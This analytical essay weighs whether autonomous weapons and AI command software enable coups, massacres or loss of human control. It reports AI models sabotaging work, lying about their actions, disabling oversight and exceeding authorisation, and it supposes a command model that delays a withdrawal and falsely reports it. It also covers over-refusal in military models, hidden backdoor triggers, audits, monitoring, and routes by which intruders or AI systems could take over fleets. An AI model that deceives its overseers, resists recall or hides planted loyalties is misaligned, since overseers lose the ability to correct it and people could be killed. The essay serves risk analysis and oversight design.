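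Fujimoto and Benz argue that commanders who compare people with faster and cheaper machines will keep choosing the machines, until operations become too complex for anyone to oversee. They suggest that each country might do best to insist that its rivals keep people in control. This would be in both sides' interest, because soldiers who can refuse to shoot protesters can also refuse to start a war. Enforcement would be difficult because the same gun can work with or without an operator.

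Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out opposition. As he reads Kulveit and colleagues' account, every feedback makes matters worse, and society moves towards catastrophe without seriously resisting. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause major conflicts before the technology arrives.

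The slide toward an automated army is not inevitable. Officers have an obvious reason to oppose it, because the machines would take their jobs and influence. But opposition has to come early to work. Soldiers and officers can still refuse further automation when a tenth of their army is automated, but they have little left to bargain with once nine-tenths is.

It is also unclear how much today's democracies depend on the need for soldiers. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has remained a democracy. But its government has no army to use against its citizens, whereas a state with an automated army could use force against its citizens without needing them as soldiers.

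### The argument from scale

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raises the related worry that small autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. A million rifles need a million people to fire them, but if weapons find their own targets, one person can launch as many as he can buy. The number of dead then no longer depends on how many people are willing to kill. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) makes the same point about AI misuse more generally, arguing that a single motivated person could do what used to take teams of experts.

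The 1994 genocide in Rwanda shows how many people it can take to carry out mass killing. The political scientist Scott Straus estimates that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part. Most estimates put the dead at between 500,000 and 800,000, or roughly two to five for every participant. The organisers needed months of propaganda, along with threats and promises of loot, to recruit so many killers.

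An army that uses remotely piloted drones still needs people who are willing to carry out its attacks. When Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in June 2025 with 117 smuggled drones, each had its own pilot, according to Zelenskyy. Suppose an army wanted to make 10,000 drone strikes in a day. If a crew of four could make ten a day, the army would need 4,000 people willing to make them. If the drones chose their own targets, the army would still need people to load and launch them, but those people would not have to know whom the drones would attack.

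Nuclear weapons already let a few people kill millions. Russell argues that autonomous weapons could be far cheaper and easier to get, would leave buildings intact and could pick out a particular group of people. The software for picking people out still makes many mistakes, but the risk of killing the wrong people may not deter someone who intends a massacre.

Other limits would remain. Arming ten thousand drones with a kilogram of explosive each would take ten tonnes, and police notice purchases that large. Nets, jammers and interceptors stop many drones in Ukraine. A city without such defences would be much more exposed, but an attacker would still have to assemble the force without anyone reporting it. Drone forces of this size are therefore a more immediate worry when governments build them, because governments can buy explosives openly and order people to keep quiet.

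### Armed groups and companies

Armed groups have acquired drones quickly. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. Ukrainian counterintelligence has investigated reports that men linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones. The cartels' attacks were increasing before those reports, so the war in Ukraine probably did not start the increase.

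Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones so far. Human pilots also flew Islamic State's drones over Mosul in 2017. Armed groups can get free target recognition software and cheap computers, so some will probably try autonomous attacks before long. But they would still need people to hold territory. A drone can frighten a town's residents, but a cartel controls the town by extorting its shops, bribing its police and knowing who talks to whom, and it needs people to collect the money.

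*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that a group outside government could build an automated army from scratch. Such a group would need enough robots, parts and ammunition to outlast the state's response, and a supply that large would probably be very hard to hide.

A company that already makes weapons would be much better placed. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin turned his mercenary company, Wagner, against the Russian government. His men took over a military headquarters in Rostov almost without resistance and drove towards Moscow, then turned back within a day. Prigozhin claimed to have 25,000 fighters, and he needed them to follow him against their own state, whereas the owner of an automated force would not need soldiers to agree.

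No company is publicly known to have its own force of this kind. The more immediate risk is probably the software in weapons that companies have sold. A manufacturer that can send updates to thousands of an army's robots may be able to change whose orders they follow, and so may an employee or spy with access to the update system.

### Technicians, suppliers and rival services

Even a highly automated force needs people to load, charge and repair it, and they could refuse. That is a real check on a long occupation or civil war, but a poor one on a coup, which may be over before the machines need maintenance. The Moscow plotters failed within three days, and a successful coup can take less. Unlike a soldier facing a crowd, a mechanic also has to decide whether to refuse before he knows what orders the robot will receive.

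Technical staff usually have no formal right to stop a weapon's use either. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) describes AI governance as full of ethics statements and impact assessments that give nobody authority to block anything. It proposes legally protected vetoes over giving AI systems to users and deploying them, but not over research or publication. A veto could help before an army buys a system, but once the army has the machines, a ruler prepared to break the constitution is unlikely to respect an engineer's veto.

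Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how little a supplier can do at that stage. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports that American forces kept using Claude to help identify targets in Iran after the government had banned it, because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove quickly. A supplier will probably find it even harder to withdraw software that the government wants to keep.

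Rival services are a more promising obstacle. If the army, the navy and the police each have their own machines, a plotter who controls one service may face the others. Many rulers have maintained rival human forces for this reason. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist, found that keeping some armed forces outside the army's command makes coups more likely to fail, though setting up a new force can itself provoke a coup.

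Soldiers' independence also has a drawback, because soldiers carry out most coups. Machines that obeyed only a lawful government could help to defeat one. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days. Those conscripts protected an elected government by disobeying their commanders. Machines would have stopped the plotters sooner if they had been programmed to obey the president, but would have helped them if programmed to obey the nearest general.

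Soldiers also commit atrocities that their governments did not want. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese villagers. Machines don't panic, take revenge or rape, and they can record everything they do. This is a good argument for using them under a government that wants to obey the law. But these traits give no protection against a government that orders a massacre, and an automated force would have no one like Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who landed between the soldiers and some of the villagers at My Lai and got those villagers out.

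### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

An obvious safeguard is to build machines that refuse some orders. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, contrast "AI henchmen", which are loyal to whoever directs them, with systems trained to refuse to commit serious crimes. They discuss an American judge's example of a president who orders commandos to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed. Nobody can meaningfully punish a machine, so the restraint would have to be part of its design. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law of agency, under which people who act for someone else must still obey the law.

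O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want Congress to fund AI agents in policing, surveillance and prosecution only if the government first proves that the agents follow the law. *Law-Following AI*, a longer article they wrote with colleagues (2025), is about agents that can do expert work on a computer. Such an agent could read a statute and reason about an order. The software in a sentry gun can't, so the command software that directs the gun would have to refuse illegal orders.

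It can also be very hard to tell which orders are unlawful. In August 1991 the Soviet vice president announced that Gorbachev was ill and that he himself was taking over, as the constitution allowed if the president could not do his job. A machine in Moscow built to follow the law would have had to work out that the illness was a lie. Plotters would surely also tell such a machine that the protesters were terrorists.

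Armies have practical reasons to dislike refusals. If one order in 10,000 is unlawful and a system judges 99 percent of orders correctly, it will wrongly refuse about 100 lawful orders for every unlawful one it stops. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) found that public models refused up to 98.2 percent of a set of soldiers' questions chosen as likely to provoke refusals. The researchers, whose company makes military models, want such models to refuse nothing. An enemy could also exploit refusals by making a lawful attack look like a crime to the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an autonomous system may act out of contact or faster than anyone can intervene, so a commander may not be able to settle a doubtful case.

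Anthropic's published rules for Claude require the model to refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Anthropic compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But Abiri notes that the rules cover the company's general models and not necessarily those it supplies to the military, where such a refusal would matter most.

Generals might more easily accept a narrower rule. Machines could carry out ordinary wartime orders but be blocked from acting against the country's own parliament, courts or citizens unless a second authority, such as a court, approved. This would rarely interfere with fighting a foreign enemy. It would interfere if an invasion reached the capital, so lawmakers would have to decide beforehand who could lift the restriction.

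*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) notes that a machine that refuses its user's orders may be doing what its developer programmed it to do. Building refusal into weapons therefore moves power from the commander to whoever controls the software. A ruler who both commands the weapons and controls their software gains a force that obeys only him.

Dividing command reduces this danger. Suppose five commanders each control a fifth of the machines, each has a 10 percent chance of joining a plot, and the plot needs three of them. If they decide independently, the plot has about a 0.9 percent chance of succeeding, compared with 10 percent if one commander controls everything. But if there is also a 2 percent chance that someone has secretly set up the software all five use so that the machines will obey the plotters, the total risk rises to nearly 3 percent, and most of it comes from the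 software. Using separate software suppliers would reduce that risk, but armies want common software because it lets thousands of machines fight together.

Auditors could look for hidden loyalties, and some evidence suggests this can work. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a language model to have a secret objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Auditors of military software would therefore need much more access than most suppliers like to give, and would have to answer to someone other than the ruler.

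Tests alone are not enough to rule out a hidden loyalty, because it may stay inactive until it receives a signal. In 2017 researchers trained software to read road signs correctly except when a stop sign had a small sticker on it. Someone could similarly train a gun's target-recognition software to misidentify people whose uniforms carry a particular badge. If the signal were a ten-digit code, a billion random tries would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding it.

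## The argument that AI systems could take or keep control of armed machines

Some researchers also worry about loss of control, in which an AI system directs armed machines towards an aim that nobody chose and the people responsible cannot correct or stop it. Unlike a hidden loyalty, which serves whoever planted it, this could happen without anyone intending it.

The argument has four steps: armies put capable AI systems into command software, some of those systems pursue aims that their operators did not intend, the machines they direct can hold power stations, factories or data centres, and people cannot take these places back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that evidence for one step in such an argument does not automatically support the others. The full sequence also can't be more likely than its least likely step. If the first three steps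 each had a 90 percent chance of happening, given the steps before them, and the last had a 1 percent chance, the chance of the full sequence would be about 0.7 percent.

### How strong each link is

AI systems are already close to command software, at least in the United States. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, report that AI models now run on the American military's classified networks and that the military's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, has had over 1.3 million users. But the argument depends on a system that can send orders to weapons without a person's approval, and no army has announced giving a language model that authority.

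In a passage that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that armies will build advanced AI into military systems within a few years, because an army that refused would be at its rivals' mercy. He thinks promises to keep a human in the loop will fail, as did earlier assurances that nobody would connect AI to the internet. Armies are starting to build advanced AI into their systems, but as far as outsiders can tell, they have not broken their promises to keep a human in the loop.

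Unintended aims are more serious than mistakes. A program that labels a tractor as a tank has made an error, but it isn't working towards anything. The argument depends on a system having an aim that conflicts with its orders and lasts long enough for the system to plan how to achieve it. Sienicki and Sienicki explain why such an aim does not require hostility or consciousness. Staying switched on and gaining more resources can help with many tasks, so a system might seek both in order to finish an ordinary job. They add that a capable system won't necessarily do so.

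There is now evidence of AI systems acting against their operators' wishes. Pistillo and colleagues report that models in research settings have sabotaged work, lied about what they had done and tried to disable their oversight. They caution that many of these experiments tried to provoke bad behaviour, so models may not behave this way in normal use. In 2026, however, several laboratories disclosed that their agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do on real computer systems. Kempkey and colleagues cite two incidents from July, one reported by OpenAI and one by the UK's AI Security Institute, as cases of loss of control.

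These incidents are better evidence than the experiments because the agents affected real systems. They are still far from showing that AI systems could take or keep control of armed machines. An agent that oversteps its limits during a task is very different from one that would keep engineers out of a power station for months.

The incidents also provide almost no evidence about the small image-recognition models inside drones and sentry guns. Such a model may kill the wrong person, but it can't hide the mistake or enlist other guns, because it can't make plans, write messages or run other programs. The incidents are more relevant to command software, where armies have begun to use the same general kind of model that the laboratories were testing, and where an order to a gun is a message on a computer network. How relevant they are depends on how much access an army gives the model.

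Kempkey and colleagues expect commanders under pressure in wartime to deploy AI systems hastily and let them act with less human approval. They also raise the opposite possibility, that commanders will insist on predictable systems because one failure could lose a battle.

Switching AI suppliers would not remove the worry. In a court hearing over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, Judge Gregory Katsas set aside the accusations against the company and said one concern remained: "The model is unpredictable." Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that other companies' models are unpredictable too.

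Holding a site is physically the weakest step in the argument. In Ukraine, soldiers usually have to occupy whatever robots take, and a data centre would be harder to hold than a trench because it needs electricity from outside. Its backup generators often have fuel for only a day or two. Opponents could cut off the outside supply by breaking the power line in one place, so the machines would have to guard all of it. With one post every 2 kilometres, a 100-kilometre line would need 50 posts. If each post lost robots as fast as the contested one in the earlier estimate, the line would need 550 replacement robots a month in total.

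The claim that people could not take a site back is the hardest to assess. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) says that a sufficiently advanced AI system might treat any control mechanism as an obstacle to its objectives and get round it. Nobody can test this, because no such system exists. The claim is also very broad, since it covers physical controls such as an engineer cutting a cable by hand, which doesn't depend on the software. It also matters how much people lose and for how long. Chin and colleagues argue that control comes in levels, so a government could lose a power station for a week and still run the country.

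### A command system that acts wrongly

Suppose a government puts a language model in charge of the machines that guard a city's power stations and tells it to keep the electricity on. Later the government orders the machines to withdraw as part of a ceasefire. Withdrawing makes a blackout slightly more likely, so a model trained too narrowly on preventing blackouts might delay the withdrawal or falsely report that the machines had left.

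The false report would be the more dangerous failure, because commanders rely mostly on the same software to see what distant machines are doing. Fujimoto and Benz describe a nuclear version of the problem, in which an imaginary command system shows flawless records of authentication and of confirmations from an ally while its internal processing moves towards a launch. Their example illustrates the worry but is not evidence that any military system behaves this way.

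Spot checks would be slow to catch such behaviour if it were rare. Suppose the system sends 10,000 orders a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, or about one every ten days. Officers who read a random 1 percent of the orders would find a harmful one about every three years. A program that checked every order and caught 95 percent of the harmful ones would miss one about every 200 days, provided it didn't share the blind spots of the system it was checking.

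Pistillo and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of this kind. They also want armies to test each model in the setting where they will use it, and to add limits that prevent harm even if testing and monitoring both fail. American rules against insider threats mostly refer to "a person", so they may not cover an AI model.

The paper overstates the similarity when it calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders. An army may run thousands of copies of a model that all have the same flaw, whereas a disloyal officer is one person. But the army can also test a copy of the model thousands of times before trusting it, which it cannot do with an officer.

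Several systems could also fail together even if each works well alone. Kempkey and colleagues warn that AI systems from different makers may interact in ways nobody predicted. In a war zone, investigators might be unable to see the failure, tell which system caused it, or reach the machines to shut them down.

### An intruder who takes over a fleet

An intruder could turn a fleet against its owner even if the army's own AI worked perfectly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists backdoors, instructions inserted by insiders, and cyber-warfare among the ways to take over an automated army. The intruder might be a foreign intelligence service or, some day, an AI system acting on its own. A human intruder would not need a misaligned AI, so this route is probably the most plausible of the three in the near future.

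An intrusion at one software supplier can spread to thousands of its customers. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update for a widely used network management program from SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The intruders spied on only a small fraction of them. A fleet whose robots all took updates from one supplier would be exposed in the same way.

An army can limit this by using several unrelated systems, but it has more systems to protect. If one system runs the whole fleet and has a 2 percent chance of being compromised in a year, the army has a 2 percent chance of losing the whole fleet. If four separate systems each run a quarter of the fleet with the same risk, the chance of losing at least a quarter rises to nearly 8 percent, but the chance of losing all of it falls to about one in six million, as long as the systems have nothing in common.

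The Anthropic case raised the question of who can change military software. The government's lawyers feared that the company could hold "an operational veto" and might have embedded restrictions that officials didn't know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. If that is right, an intruder at the supplier would also have to get the military to approve any change. But requiring approval may not help much, because hidden behaviour in a language model is very hard to find.

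Weapons that don't respond to radio messages after launch are harder to hijack, but their owner can't recall them. If they can be recalled, the order must be securely authenticated, because an enemy who could forge it would disarm the whole fleet.

An intruder could do permanent harm by controlling the fleet for only a few hours. The owner might switch off the transmitters in that time, and the robots' batteries would soon run down, allowing people to recover the machines. But by then the intruder could have used them to massacre a crowd or open a border to an invading army.

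### Dependence that makes switching off unaffordable

People can also lose control without anyone taking it from them. Chin and colleagues argue that this can happen with AI far below superintelligence. An army that came to rely on AI could keep the legal right and the technical means to switch it off, but no longer be able to bear the consequences of doing so.

The Pentagon's attempt to stop using Claude suggests how this might begin. Hegseth set a six-month deadline on 27 February 2026, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models and the Maven targeting software had switched months earlier. He said it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

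The Pentagon missed its deadline to stop using Anthropic's AI. It confirmed only in October that it had stopped, after an appeals court upheld the company's blacklisting by two votes to one on 25 September, MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports. People familiar with the matter said the military had still been using Claude the week before, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. They also said Claude had been part of Maven, so it is hard to know how complete the earlier switch was.

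This is only weak evidence of lasting dependence, because the Pentagon did remove Claude during wartime. But it replaced Claude with models from other companies, so it never had to show that it could do the same work without any such model. Using several suppliers protects the military if one fails or falls out with the government, but not if all their models share a flaw.

Armed machines could be harder to give up than a program that sorts intelligence. If the country in the earlier example switched off its border robots, it would have to find up to 3,750 soldiers to add to its 750 operators. American infantry recruits train for 22 weeks, so even if enough people volunteered on the first day, the border would be thinly guarded for about five months. A government that discovered a serious flaw in the robots' software might therefore decide to keep the robots running.

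It could avoid this by keeping a trained reserve, but that would use up much of the money and labour that the robots were supposed to save. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the availability of such replacements as the crucial difference between delegating a task and permanently losing control of it. People who could still take over the work have only delegated it, even if they rarely take it back.

### Would it be more than an industrial accident?

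Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that a single rogue weapon would be "more like an industrial accident" than a catastrophe, because physical weapons need fuel, ammunition and maintenance, and people can fit them with overrides.

This argument is convincing for one weapon, and it also puts a rough limit on what a fleet could do. A thousand armed robots with 300 rounds each would have 300,000 rounds, and most of the robots would run out of power within about a day. In a crowded city, they could still kill thousands of people, as some industrial accidents have. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal killed several thousand. But the shooting would stop once the robots ran out of ammunition or power, unless someone resupplied them.

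Mechanics might reload the robots without knowing that anything was wrong, because their work orders would look the same whether a general, an intruder or a faulty program sent them. They would probably find out if the robots started shooting civilians, but perhaps not if the robots were only guarding the wrong place or had failed to withdraw.

Overrides have a similar weakness. A switch on the robot that the software can't affect is very reliable, but someone has to walk up to an armed machine to press it. Armies can add a radio switch, but some commanders would rather not have one because an enemy may find a way to use it.

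An even better reason for doubt is that other forces could oppose the rogue machines. The same army has soldiers, aircraft and artillery that do not run on the robots' software, and other countries have their own armies. A fleet that seized a power station would have to defeat whichever of these forces its opponents sent. Armies may become less varied as they adopt common command software, and several countries could end up with the same few AI models. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures could then happen in many places at once. But two fleets with the same flaw would not necessarily cooperate, and could just as well fight each other. For now, the variety of human forces is a strong argument against a lasting takeover by machines, though a rival might use the confusion to invade instead of helping.

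An AI system able to defeat an army's safeguards might not need the army's weapons, because it could instead steal money, deceive officials or become indispensable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes estimates by David Dalrymple, a British-based AI safety researcher, that an irrecoverable loss of control through economic competition or psychological influence could be one to five years away, and human extinction 10 to 20 years away. These are one person's guesses, but if he is right about the order, control would be lost before robot armies mattered much.

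This objection is strongest when applied to the most capable systems. Weapons matter more for AI systems of middling ability, which could not build or capture an armed force but might misuse one that people had given them. Command of weapons lets such a system do great harm with less ability than it would otherwise need. It also makes people slower to intervene, since engineers who would readily shut down a faulty office program may not want to approach a building with guns around it.

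### Are cyber agents the greater danger?

Dubber and Lazar worry much more about AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks for a military. Such an agent could copy itself across many networks, and people could not be sure it was gone until they had found every copy. States would probably aim it at electricity, water and fuel supplies, because threatening these puts pressure on an enemy. Smaller countries might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if their government is destroyed. In 2025 there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

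The paper responds to the objection that these agents would be too unreliable. It argues that software can interpret network traffic, which follows published rules and comes with labels, more easily than a blurred shape on a smoky battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya, two much simpler programs that could not adapt, spread around the world in 2017 and did over $14 billion of damage. Defenders might also fail to notice a large AI model being copied, since thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes of data from companies that did not notice in time.

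But cyber agents need supplies too. A large model runs well only on powerful chips, most of which are in somebody's data centre, and splitting the model between distant computers makes it slow. Dubber and Lazar regard this as an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve in a few years. An agent that caused a long blackout would also shut down many of the computers it was running on. People can often restore power by hand. After a cyberattack in December 2015, Ukrainian engineers drove to substations and reversed most of its effects within about six hours. Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping manual controls for this reason.

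An agent that copies itself would probably be harder to get rid of than a fleet of robots, but it is less clear that it would kill more people. The laboratory incidents of 2026 support the concern about self-copying agents more directly than the concern about robots, because the agents in those incidents were acting on computer systems. The two dangers also overlap, since an agent that could break into a power company's network might be able to break into the network used to command a fleet.

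### How recent papers judge the added risk

None of these papers estimates how much armed machines add to the risk of losing control of AI. Kempkey and colleagues consider whether smaller wars make such a loss more likely, and call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses. They think the mechanisms are plausible but decline to give numbers, which they say would be false precision. Their argument also depends on smaller powers or armed groups getting very capable AI.

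Researchers disagree partly because they divide up the problem differently. Grey and Segerie class autonomous weapons as a form of human misuse, and treat AI systems that pursue the wrong goals and overdependence on AI as separate categories. They accept that most real cases will be mixtures. A language model that commands weapons could fit all three categories, because a person could misuse it, it could pursue a wrong goal, and an army could become unable to do without it. Dubber and Lazar reach their reassuring view of physical weapons by considering one rogue platform at a time, which leaves out command software that directs thousands of weapons.

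Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability either. They insist that human extinction has to be argued for separately from even a very large disaster, because people live in many places and can adapt. By that standard, the case that armed robots could help to end humanity is very weak. There is a considerably stronger case that they could make a failure of AI much deadlier, but that depends on armies giving command software powers that, as far as anyone has disclosed, it does not yet have.

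Several findings would change this assessment:

| Question | Would raise the risk | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| What may command software do? | An army lets a language model order attacks without approval | Armies keep a separate system that blocks orders no person has approved |
| Do AI agents obey recall orders? | Agents in military exercises ignore them or falsify reports | Agents obey in thousands of varied tests |
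| Can machines hold a site alone? | Robots guard, charge and reload for months without people | Unattended posts keep failing within days |
| How far does one intrusion spread? | Testers redirect several kinds of robot through one update | Testers get no further than one unit |
| Can an army work without AI? | A brigade cannot function with it switched off | A brigade manages for weeks |
| Does safety cost performance? | The most controllable models are clearly slower or weaker | They perform as well as the others |

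Kempkey and colleagues consider the last question one of the main uncertainties, because an army at war will be tempted to give up safety for speed.

Tests of whether an agent obeys recall orders would have to be extensive. If it obeyed 3,000 orders in a row, testers could be about 95 percent confident that it would disobey fewer than one in 1,000, but only under conditions like those of the test. A capable agent might also behave better when it could tell it was being tested. Switching off a brigade's AI for a week would be cheaper, and the results would be easier to interpret. An army could do this now, while it still has enough soldiers to manage without the machines.
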